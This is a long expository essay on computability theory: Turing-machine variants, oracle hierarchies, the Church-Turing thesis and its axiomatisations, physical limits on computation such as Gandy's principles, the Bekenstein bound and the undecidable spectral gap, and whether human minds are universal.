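A third stack does not let a machine compute anything new, because a Turing machine can simulate any fixed number of stacks. It divides its tape into parallel tracks, one for each stack, so that each square holds one symbol from every track. The number of possible combinations is finite, so the machine can treat each combination as a single symbol. A machine with two stacks can simulate this Turing machine, so it can compute anything that a machine with three or more stacks can.

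The second stack adds computational power because the machine can use it to store what it removes from the first. The machine can then reach any symbol without losing the others, and a third stack can only save time.

### Additions that change only the speed

Extra tapes don't help either, for the same reason. A machine with one tape can keep the contents of several tapes on separate tracks and mark where each head is. In T steps, the heads can't move more than about 2T squares apart, so the one-tape machine takes on the order of T steps to simulate each step, and T² steps in all.

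Nondeterminism is a more powerful addition. A nondeterministic machine may have several rules for the same situation, and it accepts if at least one series of choices leads it to accept. An ordinary Turing machine can simulate it by trying every series of one choice, then every series of two, and so on. It goes in order of length because a single series might run forever. With two options at each step, there are 2^100 series of 100 choices. Whether an ordinary machine can always avoid such an enormous slowdown is closely related to whether P and NP differ. But the simulation always works eventually, so nondeterminism doesn't let a Turing machine solve any new problems.

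Suppose instead that a machine tosses a fair coin and gives the right answer more than half the time on every input. An ordinary Turing machine can simulate both outcomes of each toss, going one toss deeper each time, and add up the probabilities of the runs that have ended with each answer. Once the total for one answer exceeds one half, that answer is right. This method requires a coin whose odds a Turing machine can calculate, so it doesn't apply to Siegelmann's coin, whose chance of landing heads is uncomputable.

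### Robustness and universality

Finite automata, like Turing machines, keep the same power under many changes to their design, yet pushdown automata and Turing machines can both do more. This kind of robustness therefore doesn't show that Turing machines are the most powerful machines possible. Trinity College Dublin's *Turing machines* notes that an ordinary finite automaton can simulate any nondeterministic one. It does this by keeping track of the set of states that the nondeterministic machine could be in. A machine with k states has only 2^k such sets, so the simulator is still finite, with at most 2^k states. Allowing a finite automaton to move back and forth over its input without writing doesn't increase its power either.

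Robustness is still informative, because not every class of machines has it. Nondeterminism makes pushdown automata more powerful, for example. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can recognise strings that read the same in both directions by guessing where the middle is, and no deterministic one can. So robustness is a sign that a class is a natural one, but it doesn't show that no more powerful class exists. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, make a similar point about the many definitions of computability. They quote the logician Georg Kreisel's question, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?", and consider the agreement among the definitions weak evidence that they cover everything people can calculate by rule.

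Universality separates Turing machines from finite automata, because no finite automaton is universal. A universal finite automaton, U, would read a description of any finite automaton followed by an input, and accept exactly when that automaton would accept the input. Suppose U exists and has k states. For each n, there is a finite automaton that accepts only the string of n a's. If U reads the descriptions of the first k + 1 of these automata separately, two of the descriptions must leave it in the same state, because it has only k states. Say these two describe the automata for i a's and for j a's. If the input is then i a's, U gives the same answer in both cases. But the first automaton accepts i a's and the second rejects them, so U is wrong about one of them and cannot be universal. *On the Existence of Universal Finite or Pushdown Automata* (Kudlek, 2012) gives a similar proof.

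Transducers are finite automata that also produce output. *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers* (2010) points out that there is no universal transducer, even when transducers are described in a form that a finite automaton can check. So, at least for transducers, U's failure isn't due only to being unable to check whether a description is properly written.

The proof assumes that whoever writes the description ignores the input. Otherwise, they could work out the answer and write it down, and U would only have to read it. To prevent this, Kudlek allows only encodings that a deterministic transducer can produce. Under this condition, he proves that not even a pushdown automaton can simulate every finite automaton. It would have to check whether the second half of a string repeats the first, but a stack returns symbols in reverse order.

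The result changes if the encoder may copy the whole description after every symbol of the input. Kudlek shows that one pushdown automaton can then simulate every pushdown automaton that reads a symbol at each step, because it has a fresh copy of the rules for each step. A universal Turing machine doesn't need the copies, since it can reread the description on its tape repeatedly.

According to *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009), for any number k, there is a finite automaton that can simulate all those with at most k states, but any such automaton must have more than k states. A universal Turing machine, however, can simulate machines with far more states than it has.

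This difference is important, and Aaronson's 2008 argument used it. But universality only means that a single Turing machine can simulate all the others. It doesn't show that every possible machine is a Turing machine. Machines with an oracle for the halting problem are a counterexample, because they have a universal machine too, yet they can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Their universal machine simulates any other from its description, step by step, and whenever the simulated machine queries its oracle, the universal machine makes the same query to its own.

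### The ladder of oracle machines

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing imagined having some way of solving problems about whole numbers, "a kind of oracle as it were". He said nothing more about it except that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle machine follows a table of rules like any other machine, except that from one special state it moves to one of two other states, depending on whether the statement it has marked on its tape is true.

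Turing's oracle could answer any question equivalent to asking whether a given ordinary machine prints digits forever. Many mathematical problems have this form. Turing pointed out that Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, is one of them, and he showed that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is another.

Even so, oracle machines can't solve every problem. Turing proved this with his argument for ordinary machines, which he said "may be taken over directly". The halting problem proof carries over just as easily. Suppose that H, a machine with a halting oracle, could determine whether any program halts on any input, even if the program also uses the oracle. We could then use H to build the same contrary machine, D, as in the ordinary proof. Since D contains H, it is also a program that uses the oracle, so H should correctly determine whether D halts when given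 its own text. But on that input D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H can't exist.

The proof assumes only that the machines have finite descriptions, that one program can use another, and that a program can be made to loop forever, so it does not depend on what the machines can compute.

A more powerful oracle could solve the halting problem for these oracle machines. It would also solve the ordinary halting problem, because an ordinary program is just an oracle program that never asks anything. But machines with the more powerful oracle have their own halting problem, which they can't solve. Theorists call the move from one level to the next the Turing jump. The first few levels look like this:

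| Machine | A question it can answer about every program |
|---|---|
| Turing machine | Does it stop on this input within a million steps? |
| Turing machine with a halting oracle | Does it ever stop on this input? |
| One jump higher | Does it stop on every input? |
| Two jumps higher | Does it stop on all but finitely many inputs? |

The third question, whether a program stops on every input, can be restated as a halting question about a machine with a halting oracle. The machine tries the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, uses the oracle to check whether the program stops on each one, and halts at the first input where it does not. The program stops on every input exactly when this search runs forever, and an oracle one jump higher can determine whether it does.

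The levels don't depend on the choice of programming language. As Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* explains, an oracle that answers halting questions about one universal system can also answer them about any system it can simulate, once the input is translated. There are also levels beyond those reached by finitely many jumps. A single oracle could answer the halting questions from all the numbered levels, but the machines that used it would have a halting problem of their own.

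Mathematics therefore contains an endless hierarchy of models more powerful than Turing machines. Finlayson's claim is still defensible because he limits it to "any reasonable model of computation", but whether it holds then depends on which models count as reasonable.

### Blank tape and correct answers

The step from Turing machines to oracle machines is unlike the step from finite automata to Turing machines. A Turing machine that stops has used only a finite part of its tape. For example, the machine that matches a's with b's has four states and five possible symbols, counting the blank. On a tape of ten squares, there are 4 × 10 × 5^10 possible combinations of state, position and contents, or about 390 million. A machine with one state for each combination could do the same work without a tape. It would fail only when the input was too long, and a larger one could handle any given longer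 input. Going from finite automata to Turing machines therefore replaces a fixed, finite memory with a finite memory that can grow.

An oracle machine that stops has also used only finitely many of its oracle's answers, and an ordinary machine could have stored those answers in a table. But each new entry in the table has to be correct, like each new digit in one of Siegelmann's weights. No fixed program can keep producing correct entries without limit, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

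The accelerating machine and the computer orbiting a black hole need infinitely many steps rather than an unlimited supply of correct answers. Extra memory, states, tapes or stacks provide neither.

### Kleene's attempt to refute Church

In the early 1930s, mathematicians had good reason to suspect that any exact definition of the computable functions would leave some out. This had already happened with the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. Adding n to a number, for instance, means adding 1 n times, and multiplying a number by n means starting from 0 and adding that number n times. The logician Thoralf Skolem showed in 1923 how much of arithmetic such functions cover. Dershowitz and Gurevich quote a later logician, Henk Barendregt, who says that for some time people thought the primitive recursive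 functions were all the computable ones.

A diagonal argument shows that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, meaning that they can't be computed by a program whose loops each repeat a number of times set before the loop starts. Every such program is a finite text, so a clerk could list those that take one whole number as input, from shortest to longest. If they compute the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, we can define a new function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. For example, if the list began with the functions 0, n and n², then d(1) would be 1, d(2) would be 3 and d(3) would be 10. The clerk can calculate d(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1, and the program will always finish because its loops always end. But d differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not primitive recursive.

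In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof that a more natural function also lies outside the class. Adding functions of this kind produces a larger class, but a diagonal argument then gives a computable function outside that class too. Kleene's *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) describes how Rózsa Péter developed a series of such levels in the 1930s. The same diagonal argument applies to any programming language whose programs all stop, provided that a mechanical procedure can tell which texts are valid programs. Some function that is computable for every input will have no program in that language.

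Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's at Princeton, had been testing how many functions the lambda calculus could define. Even subtracting 1 was difficult, because Church represented the number n by an instruction to do something n times, and it is easier to add repetitions than to remove them. Kleene solved the problem in a dentist's office in early 1932. He started with 1, 1, 1 and, at each step, dropped the first number and added a new last number that was one larger than the old last number. This gives 1, 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 4. After n steps, the first number is n − 1, except that it is 1 when n is 1, because Church's numbers started at 1. Church said he had nearly convinced himself that subtracting 1 couldn't be done.

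Kleene defined every computable function he could think of in the lambda calculus. When Church proposed that the lambda calculus covers all functions people can calculate by following a fixed method, Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument. He soon saw that the argument didn't work and became "overnight a supporter of the thesis".

The problem is easiest to see with programs. All programs that take one whole number as input, including those that sometimes run forever, can be listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Consider a program that takes n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. This program is also on the list, say as pₖ. When its input is k, it has to run itself on k before it can add 1, and that run has to do the same, so it never stops and produces no value. There would be a contradiction only if it did produce a value, because that value would have to equal itself plus 1.

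A partial function is one that may have no value for some inputs. Including partial functions protects the class from Kleene's argument. To get outside the class, he would have needed a function with a value for every n, such as the one that equals pₙ(n) + 1 if pₙ stops on n, and 0 if it doesn't. This function exists, but computing it requires finding out which programs stop, which a machine with a halting oracle can do and no Turing machine can. The diagonal argument therefore still leads to the next level of computational power, but a clerk can't carry out all the computations at that level.

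Kleene's failure was good evidence for Church's claim, because it showed that the method that had defeated the earlier candidate didn't work against this one. It doesn't show that Turing machines are the most powerful machines possible. The same argument also fails for the partial functions that halting-oracle machines can compute, if the program meant to compute something outside that class may use only the same oracle. Kleene's failure does explain why there is no endless series of levels like Péter's for clerks following rules.

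Kleene later proved that adding one operation to the primitive recursive functions is enough to produce all the computable ones. The operation is a search for the smallest number with some property, with no limit set in advance on how far to look. His normal form theorem shows that a program never has to use this kind of search more than once. As with stacks, there is a threshold, and allowing a second unlimited search doesn't increase what programs can compute.

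### Deriving the thesis from axioms

According to a letter from Church to Kleene, Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church answered that if Gödel suggested any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would try to prove that the lambda calculus already covered it. Gödel changed his mind only after reading Turing, who had based his definition on what a person does when calculating.

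Dershowitz and Gurevich also consider Turing's analysis by far the best argument for the thesis, but they find weaknesses in its details. For instance, they doubt that a calculating person always has only finitely many states of mind. They also ask how we can be sure that a string of symbols can represent every kind of data a person might use, such as a diagram. Gödel reportedly suggested stating the generally accepted properties of calculation as axioms and seeing what followed from them.

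Sieg (2008), in *Church Without Dogma*, turns Turing's assumptions about the limits of a person calculating by rule into exact axioms. The person can recognise only a limited number of arrangements of symbols at a glance, can change only what is in view, and can shift attention only a limited distance at each step. Sieg proves that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that meets these axioms. Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, discusses the same approach in terms of what Sieg calls computable dynamical systems, which also cover the kind of machine Robin Gandy described.

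Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted axioms that didn't depend on any particular way of writing down the data. They use four:

1. An algorithm goes through a series of separate states, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, which means a collection of objects with operations on them. Only the structure matters, so the thickness of the paper, for example, makes no difference.
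3. A fixed, finite description determines every step, so no step can depend on examining an unlimited amount of the current state.
4. At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable.

The first three axioms apply to all step-by-step procedures, including ones that work with exact complex numbers. Gurevich had already proved that a type of idealised program called an abstract state machine can imitate any such procedure step by step. The fourth axiom requires every operation available at the start to be computable. Each step combines only a limited number of operations, so a Turing machine can work out the result of any step, and therefore of any finite series of steps. A Turing machine can thus compute any function on whole numbers that is computed by an algorithm satisfying all four axioms.

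The proof is sound, but two of its axioms exclude the main proposals for stronger machines. The first axiom excludes the accelerating machine, because it allows no state after an infinite series of others. It also excludes analogue processes, which change continuously. The fourth axiom excludes oracles and operations on real numbers of infinite precision, including Siegelmann's networks. Dershowitz and Gurevich say openly that they included it to ensure that an algorithm doesn't start with uncomputable abilities.

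They also drop that restriction and show, by the same reasoning, that an algorithm that starts with an oracle can compute only what a Turing machine with that oracle can compute. So a procedure made of finite steps never gets above the level of the operations it starts with, whichever level of the ladder that is. This is close to Davis's complaint about uncomputable inputs.

Logicians disagree about whether such a derivation proves Church's thesis. Kleene thought the thesis could not be proved because the everyday idea of calculation is too vague, while others, such as Elliott Mendelson, thought a proof was possible. They disagree partly because the thesis has several interpretations, which Boker and Dershowitz try to organize in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* As a claim about people following rules, it now has very strong support. Someone who rejects it has to say which axiom a person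 with pencil and paper could break, and it is hard to see how a person could finish infinitely many steps or start with an infinite supply of correct answers. A hypercomputer would break the first or fourth axiom, but this does not show that one cannot be built, because the axioms describe only calculation by rule.

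## Whether physical law keeps every machine within Turing's limit

Mathematicians can define endless levels of machines more powerful than Turing's, so only physics can rule out their existence. David Deutsch made this point in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He wrote that there is no function that logic forbids a physical machine from computing, and that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that behave like numbers being added. Under different laws, we might be able to define addition but not compute it.

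### Modest and bold versions

The physical Church-Turing thesis has several versions, and evidence against one may not count against another. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes a modest version from a bold one in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. The bold version also covers physical systems that aren't computers. Copeland and Shagrir state the bold version in *Physical Computability Theses* as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. They add a "super-bold" version, on which a Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future.

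The solar system shows the difference. The planets aren't computing anything, so the modest version doesn't apply to them. If the bold version is true, a Turing machine can predict their positions on any given date, to the nearest kilometre if necessary. If the super-bold version is true, it can also determine whether any planet will ever escape. Determining this might be impossible even if every prediction for a given date were possible, just as a Turing machine can work out what a program will be doing after a million steps but can't determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

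The modest version is the claim that no hypercomputer can exist. Aaronson's argument also assumes that an ordinary computer could simulate any AI, which in general requires the bold version. But if the AI runs on an ordinary digital computer, another computer can simulate it whichever version is true.

### Gandy's principles

In 1980 Robin Gandy tried to extend Turing's analysis of what human clerks can compute to machines. He set out four principles that he thought every machine working in separate, definite steps must satisfy, and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine satisfying them can. Two of the principles require the machine's state to be describable as a finite structure of parts within parts, nested only to a limited depth. As Copeland and Shagrir explain in *Physical Computation* (2007), the other two require that the machine consist of basic parts of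 limited size and a limited number of types, and that each change to a part depend only on a limited neighbourhood around it. Gandy based the last requirement on two physical assumptions, that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light.

A Turing machine changes one square at a time, whereas a Gandy machine can change any number of parts at once, which *Practical intractability* (2012) calls the important difference between them. The theorem therefore covers parallel computers as well as sequential ones.

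Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, give a short proof from similar assumptions. They assume that the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, that a finite region has only finitely many possible states, and that influences travel at a limited speed. They also assume that everything outside some finite region starts in a blank state, and that the active region is still finite at every later time.

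The proof divides space into equal cubes and time into steps too short for any influence to travel further than the width of a cube. The next state of a cube then depends only on its present state and those of the 26 cubes around it. Each cube has the same finite set of possible states, so a single finite table gives the next state of every cube. If each cube had only two states, the table would have 2^27 rows, or about 134 million. A Turing machine can store any finite table and apply it to each active cube in turn, so it can work out the state of the whole system after any number of steps. For real matter the table would be enormous and nobody would know how to fill it in, but the theorem only requires that it exists.

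Arrighi and Dowek also show that the proof needs every assumption. If a cube could have infinitely many states, it could hold any whole number n, and the laws of nature might change that number in one way if program n stops and in another if it doesn't. If the laws could vary from place to place, the nth cube in a row might change only if program n stops. If the starting state could fill all of space, it could already record which programs stop. Such worlds would be bizarre but not contradictory.

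*The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out that the limits on size and speed are both needed. Imagine infinitely many machines that each check one whole number and report to a central server. If the machines have a minimum size, most of them are too far away to report in time unless signal speed is unlimited. But machines 1 metre, 1/2 metre, 1/4 metre and so on in width would all fit within two metres, and could report in time even with a limit on signal speed.

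Researchers dispute how widely Gandy's principles apply. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine a buildable device that would violate them. Copeland and Shagrir argue in *Physical Computation* that some idealised physical machines fall outside them and compute functions that no Turing machine can. These views are compatible, because an idealised machine may be impossible to build. Gandy's theorem covers deterministic machines that change in discrete steps, and it gives their state only after a finite number of steps. It therefore doesn't rule out the computer orbiting a black hole, which respects the speed of light but lets an observer learn the result of infinitely many steps. Borsten and Kim note that each physical theory has its own version of the physical thesis, which can be true for one theory and false for another.

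### Quantum theory and Deutsch's principle

Gandy's assumption of finitely many states conflicts with quantum theory, because even a single qubit can be in infinitely many combinations of 0 and 1. Arrighi and Dowek replace this assumption with another, that a measurement of a finite region has finitely many possible outcomes. They also exclude combinations whose proportions are uncomputable numbers. With these changes, a version of Gandy's theorem holds for quantum systems.

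The general rules of quantum theory don't exclude hypercomputers. Those rules allow any change that is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1. As Michael Nielsen pointed out, one such change flips a bit if program n stops and leaves it alone if program n runs forever. Making the change twice restores the bit, so it is reversible. A device that could make this change for every n would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. But no known force acts this way, and no fixed program for a quantum computer could make the change for every n, because a Turing machine could simulate that program.

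A Turing machine can also simulate continuous systems by dividing space and time into small steps, with smaller steps giving more accuracy. The work may grow exponentially, as it does with qubits, but this only makes the simulation slower. According to Copeland and Shagrir, the known laws of physics, with few exceptions, lead to computable results in this approximate sense. This is good evidence for the bold thesis, although physicists still have no accepted theory of quantum gravity to test it against.

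Deutsch's 1985 principle states that a universal machine working "by finite means" can simulate every finite physical system perfectly, not just approximately. In such a machine, only a finite part changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description. A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because they have a continuous range of possible states and there aren't enough finite inputs to describe them all. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate every real finite system. But the functions of whole numbers it can compute are exactly those a Turing machine can compute, so it doesn't exceed Turing's limit.

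Deutsch considered his principle a claim about nature, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could directly contradict the conservation of energy, because that law doesn't specify how to measure energy. But if experiments strongly supported a theory in which energy wasn't conserved, physicists would have to give it up. Deutsch's principle could be refuted indirectly in the same way.

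Randomness is a problem for the bold thesis. A Turing machine can calculate the probability of each result of a quantum measurement, but not which result will occur. Church proved in 1940 that an infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable, so Copeland argues that a source producing random digits forever would refute the bold thesis. But like an uncomputable number chosen at random, such a source would not help solve the halting problem.

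Piccinini's modest version deals with this by counting a process as computing a function only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values they want. In *Deflating Hypercomputation*, he argues that every recent proposal for a hypercomputer fails this requirement. A box that reliably answered halting questions would meet the requirement and refute the modest thesis, so the thesis isn't true by definition.

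### The Bekenstein bound

The strongest physical reason to doubt that any device can hold unlimited information comes from black hole physics. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere with radius R metres and total mass m kilograms, counting energy as mass, can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits. Otherwise, he reasoned, dropping the contents into a black hole could reduce the total entropy (a measure of disorder) of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The argument is widely accepted, but nobody has been able to test the bound directly.

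The Bekenstein bound limits a two-kilogram laptop that fits in a sphere with a radius of 20 centimetres to about 10^43 bits. A laptop that can store a terabyte uses about 10^13. Both numbers allow only finitely many states, so no future material could make the laptop more than a finite automaton. If Aaronson's estimate of 10^122 qubits for the largest region anyone could ever use is right, no physical object will ever be a Turing machine in the full sense. The Bekenstein bound therefore seems to put every real machine below Turing's level, which is a stricter limit than the physical thesis, which only forbids machines above that level.

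"Turing-complete" still applies to a laptop's design, because the same processor and programs would work with any amount of added memory. The Turing machine is also a far more useful model of the laptop than a finite automaton is. A program that matches a's with b's takes a few lines, while a table of the laptop's states would have about 2^(10^13) rows.

For some tasks, a large finite automaton would give the same answers as a Turing machine on every input that could ever exist. Even if every one of Aaronson's 10^122 qubits held one letter of a string, a machine could count the a's with 406 bits of memory, because 2^406 is more than 10^122. A finite automaton of that size would correctly check every possible string of a's and b's that could fit in those qubits. Other tasks, such as checking whether the second half of a string repeats the first, can need memory in proportion to the length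 of the input, so they reach the memory limit on much shorter inputs. Whether an object counts as past the threshold therefore depends on both its design and a supply of extra memory from outside the object.

Someone might try to escape the bound by storing information in ever finer detail. Copeland and Shagrir consider a tape whose squares keep halving in width, which requires infinitely divisible matter, as Davies's shrinking machines do. They also discuss Cris Moore's 1990 system, in which a particle bounces between mirrors inside a square and its exact position represents the contents of a Turing machine's tape. Any error in the position doubles with each round. To predict the position after k rounds to within half the square's width, an observer has to measure the starting position to within 2^-(k+1) times the width. For a square one metre wide, predicting the position after 115 rounds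 would require an accuracy finer than the Planck length.

### A wave with an uncomputable future

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a wave that starts in a computable state but later reaches an uncomputable one. It obeys the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound and light. If such a wave could physically exist, it would count against the bold thesis.

The example depends on the difference between height and slope. Suppose a wave in three dimensions starts at rest, with height f(r) at every point a distance r from the centre. If it travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. A very low ripple can still have a steep slope if it is narrow enough, so it can produce a large height when it converges on the centre.

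We can use such ripples to store the answers to halting questions. We choose a distance from the centre for each program, and put a ripple at the nth distance only if program n stops. If it stops after s steps, we make the ripple 2^-s high and narrow enough that its slope doesn't depend on s. A computer can calculate f near that distance to within 2^-20 by running program n for only 20 steps, since any ripple from a later stop is too low to matter. So f is computable. But its slope near that distance depends on whether program n ever stops, and so does the height of the wave when it reaches the centre.

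According to Copeland and Shagrir, the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky objected that such a complicated starting state would hardly arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. Limited precision would also be a problem for anyone who tried to create the wave deliberately. If they shaped it to within 2^-20, they would leave out the ripple for every program that stops after more than about 20 steps, and those are the programs they would most want an answer for.

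Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong gave a more mathematical reply in 2002, proving that a Turing machine can calculate the later wave if it has the slope of the starting wave as well as its height. It can also do this if we measure the difference between two waves by energy, since a narrow enough ripple carries almost no energy even when it is steep. The uncomputability therefore comes from describing the starting wave only by its height. They concluded that the example probably wouldn't help anyone build a wave computer that beats a Turing machine, which their result makes very plausible.

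### Undecidable questions about materials

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and it largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a material has a spectral gap. The proof concerns an idealised material made of particles on a square grid, all interacting with their neighbours by the same rule. The material is gapped if the gap stays above some fixed size as the grid grows without limit, and gapless if the energies just above the lowest one merge into a continuous range.

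The proof turns halting questions into questions about energy:

1. It starts with interactions that make the lowest-energy state a record of every step of a computation, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman.
2. It assigns extra energy to the symbol that shows the computation has stopped.
3. The extra energy from one computation would become negligible as the grid grew. The proof therefore adds a pattern of tiles that never repeats and that contains squares of many sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each. If the program stops, the number of copies that reach the end grows with the area of the grid, and so does the extra energy.
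4. It combines all this with a gapless system. The extra energy pushes that system's continuous range of energies far above the lowest level, which leaves a gap.

The finished material is gapped if the program stops and gapless if it runs forever. An algorithm that could tell which materials have a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

This doesn't make the material a hypercomputer. A Turing machine can calculate the energies for a grid of any given size. The undecidable question concerns a grid that grows without limit. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a growing grid may look gapless until a large gap suddenly appears, and that no algorithm can calculate in general the size at which this happens. Finding no gap in a sample, however large, doesn't rule out a gap in a larger one, just as a program still running after a million steps may halt later. Copeland and Shagrir treat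 the result as a challenge to the super-bold thesis only.

The result may also depend on perfect precision. In 2020 Cubitt and others extended it to particles in a single row, where marker particles divide the row into segments that each run a copy of the computation. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, show that a tiny change makes the problem solvable. In the original version, each marker adds only slightly less energy than its segment removes, and this difference shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If each marker adds slightly more energy, the increase outweighs the difference for all segments beyond a certain length. Programs that need longer segments then have no effect on the gap, so a computer can solve the problem by checking finitely many lengths. By their formulas, when the main interactions have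 a strength of about 1, adding 10^-30 to each marker's energy is enough to outweigh the difference for every segment of seven or more particles.

Nobody knows whether the result for grids is as fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think no such simple change would disrupt it, because the pattern of tiles is much more rigid. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their materials are highly artificial and that they don't know whether the result would survive small changes.

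### The claim that physics has a non-algorithmic layer

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from undecidability, that the universe can't be a simulation. They assume that a final theory of physics would consist of finitely many axioms from which results could be calculated. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They also use Alfred Tarski's proof that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin's proof that it can't prove any particular statement to be more complex than a certain limit. They infer that a complete account of nature needs a "non-algorithmic" layer that determines which of the unprovable statements are true. They argue that a simulation would lack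 this layer because it would be an algorithm.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent reply, Redden (2025) objects that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. Any computer can apply these rules to a finite pattern for as many steps as we like. Yet the game is Turing-complete, so no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. Computing the next step doesn't require an answer to that question.

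Redden's objection is correct, and it undermines the main argument of Faizal and colleagues. Undecidable questions about the universe would count against the super-bold thesis, but they need to refute the bold thesis to show that no computer could simulate the universe. They would have to find a process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question. They suggest that the detailed states of black holes might correspond to Gödel's unprovable truths, but they don't derive this from any physical theory. But Redden also says that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". If he means the physical thesis, he is assuming what is in dispute.

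### Could anyone recognise a hypercomputer?

Suppose someone claims to have a box that solves the halting problem. You enter a program, and the box displays "stops" or "never stops". *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) reports a suggestion that the debate about the physical thesis is really about whether we could ever confirm such a claim.

Deutsch described a test that could show the box is wrong. An ordinary computer lists all the programs that stop, by running more and more of them for longer and longer. If the list ever includes a program that the box had classified as never stopping, the claim is false.

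However, no number of correct answers could prove the claim, because an ordinary computer could have the same answers stored in a table, as with Siegelmann's weights. More fundamentally, an ordinary computer could eventually find every answer that we could check directly. We would check an answer by running the program until it stops or by proving that it never will, and the computer can do the same by running the program while searching through all possible proofs from the same axioms. If the box correctly answered a hundred unsolved mathematical problems, and mathematicians later confirmed the answers, it would have shown great mathematical ability without doing anything that a Turing machine can't.

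A long list of correct answers can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose you ask which of 1,000 programs eventually stop, and a person hidden in the box guesses that exactly 613 do. Given plenty of time, they could run all 1,000 side by side until 613 had stopped, then answer that the other 387 never will. If that one guess at a number from 0 to 1,000 was right, all 1,000 answers would be correct.

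Deutsch thought it was a fallacy to conclude that we could never know. Nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of the sums a pocket calculator can do, and checking them only compares one machine with another. We trust the calculator because we have a well-tested theory of how it works. A physical theory could give us the same kind of reason to trust the box. Deutsch added that the theory would have to make other predictions we could test, and that its claim about the box would have to be inseparable from the rest of the theory.

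Deutsch is right in principle, but a hypercomputer would be much harder to trust than a calculator. Engineers can test each of the few simple operations that a calculator performs. The known designs for hypercomputers rely on infinitely many steps or infinite precision, but experiments can test a theory only over finite times and to finite precision. A rival theory that keeps the machine within Turing's limit could therefore always fit every result so far. Physicists might still reasonably prefer the theory that allows hypercomputers if it were much simpler than its rivals. Their confidence in the machine would then come mainly from the theory's success elsewhere, rather than from the machine's own answers.

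## Whether human minds stand below, at or above the threshold

Even if no machine can compute more than a Turing machine can, it doesn't follow that humans can understand every machine. Aaronson's argument also requires humans to be universal in some way that dogs and mice are not. Otherwise the same reasoning would show that a patient enough dog could understand us.

### Mice and Rule 110

In the comments under *The Singularity Is Far*, Anna Salamon asked Aaronson whether humans are Turing-complete in any natural sense. The best sense she could find was that a person with pen, paper and some training can imitate a Turing machine, but she thought the same was probably true of mice. A trainer could teach them to apply Wolfram's Rule 110 and give them a device for recording the results, and a biologist might engineer micro-organisms to do the same. This sense of "universal" groups mice with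 humans and "Jupiter brains" (imagined planet-sized computers), so Aaronson needed a sense that excluded mice.

Rule 110 works on a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Every other cell stays as it is. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule gives:

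| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000001 |
| 1 | 000011 |
| 2 | 000111 |
| 3 | 001101 |
| 4 | 011111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

Some small patterns travel along the row against a certain repeating background and keep their shape until they collide. Matthew Cook used these patterns as symbols in his proof that the rule is Turing-complete, and arranged their collisions to carry out a simple kind of program called a cyclic tag system. Such a system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings that it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first digit of its string and, if that digit was a 1, adds the current item on the list to the end. Cook showed that these systems can simulate any Turing machine. His version needed exponentially many steps, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced this to a polynomial number.

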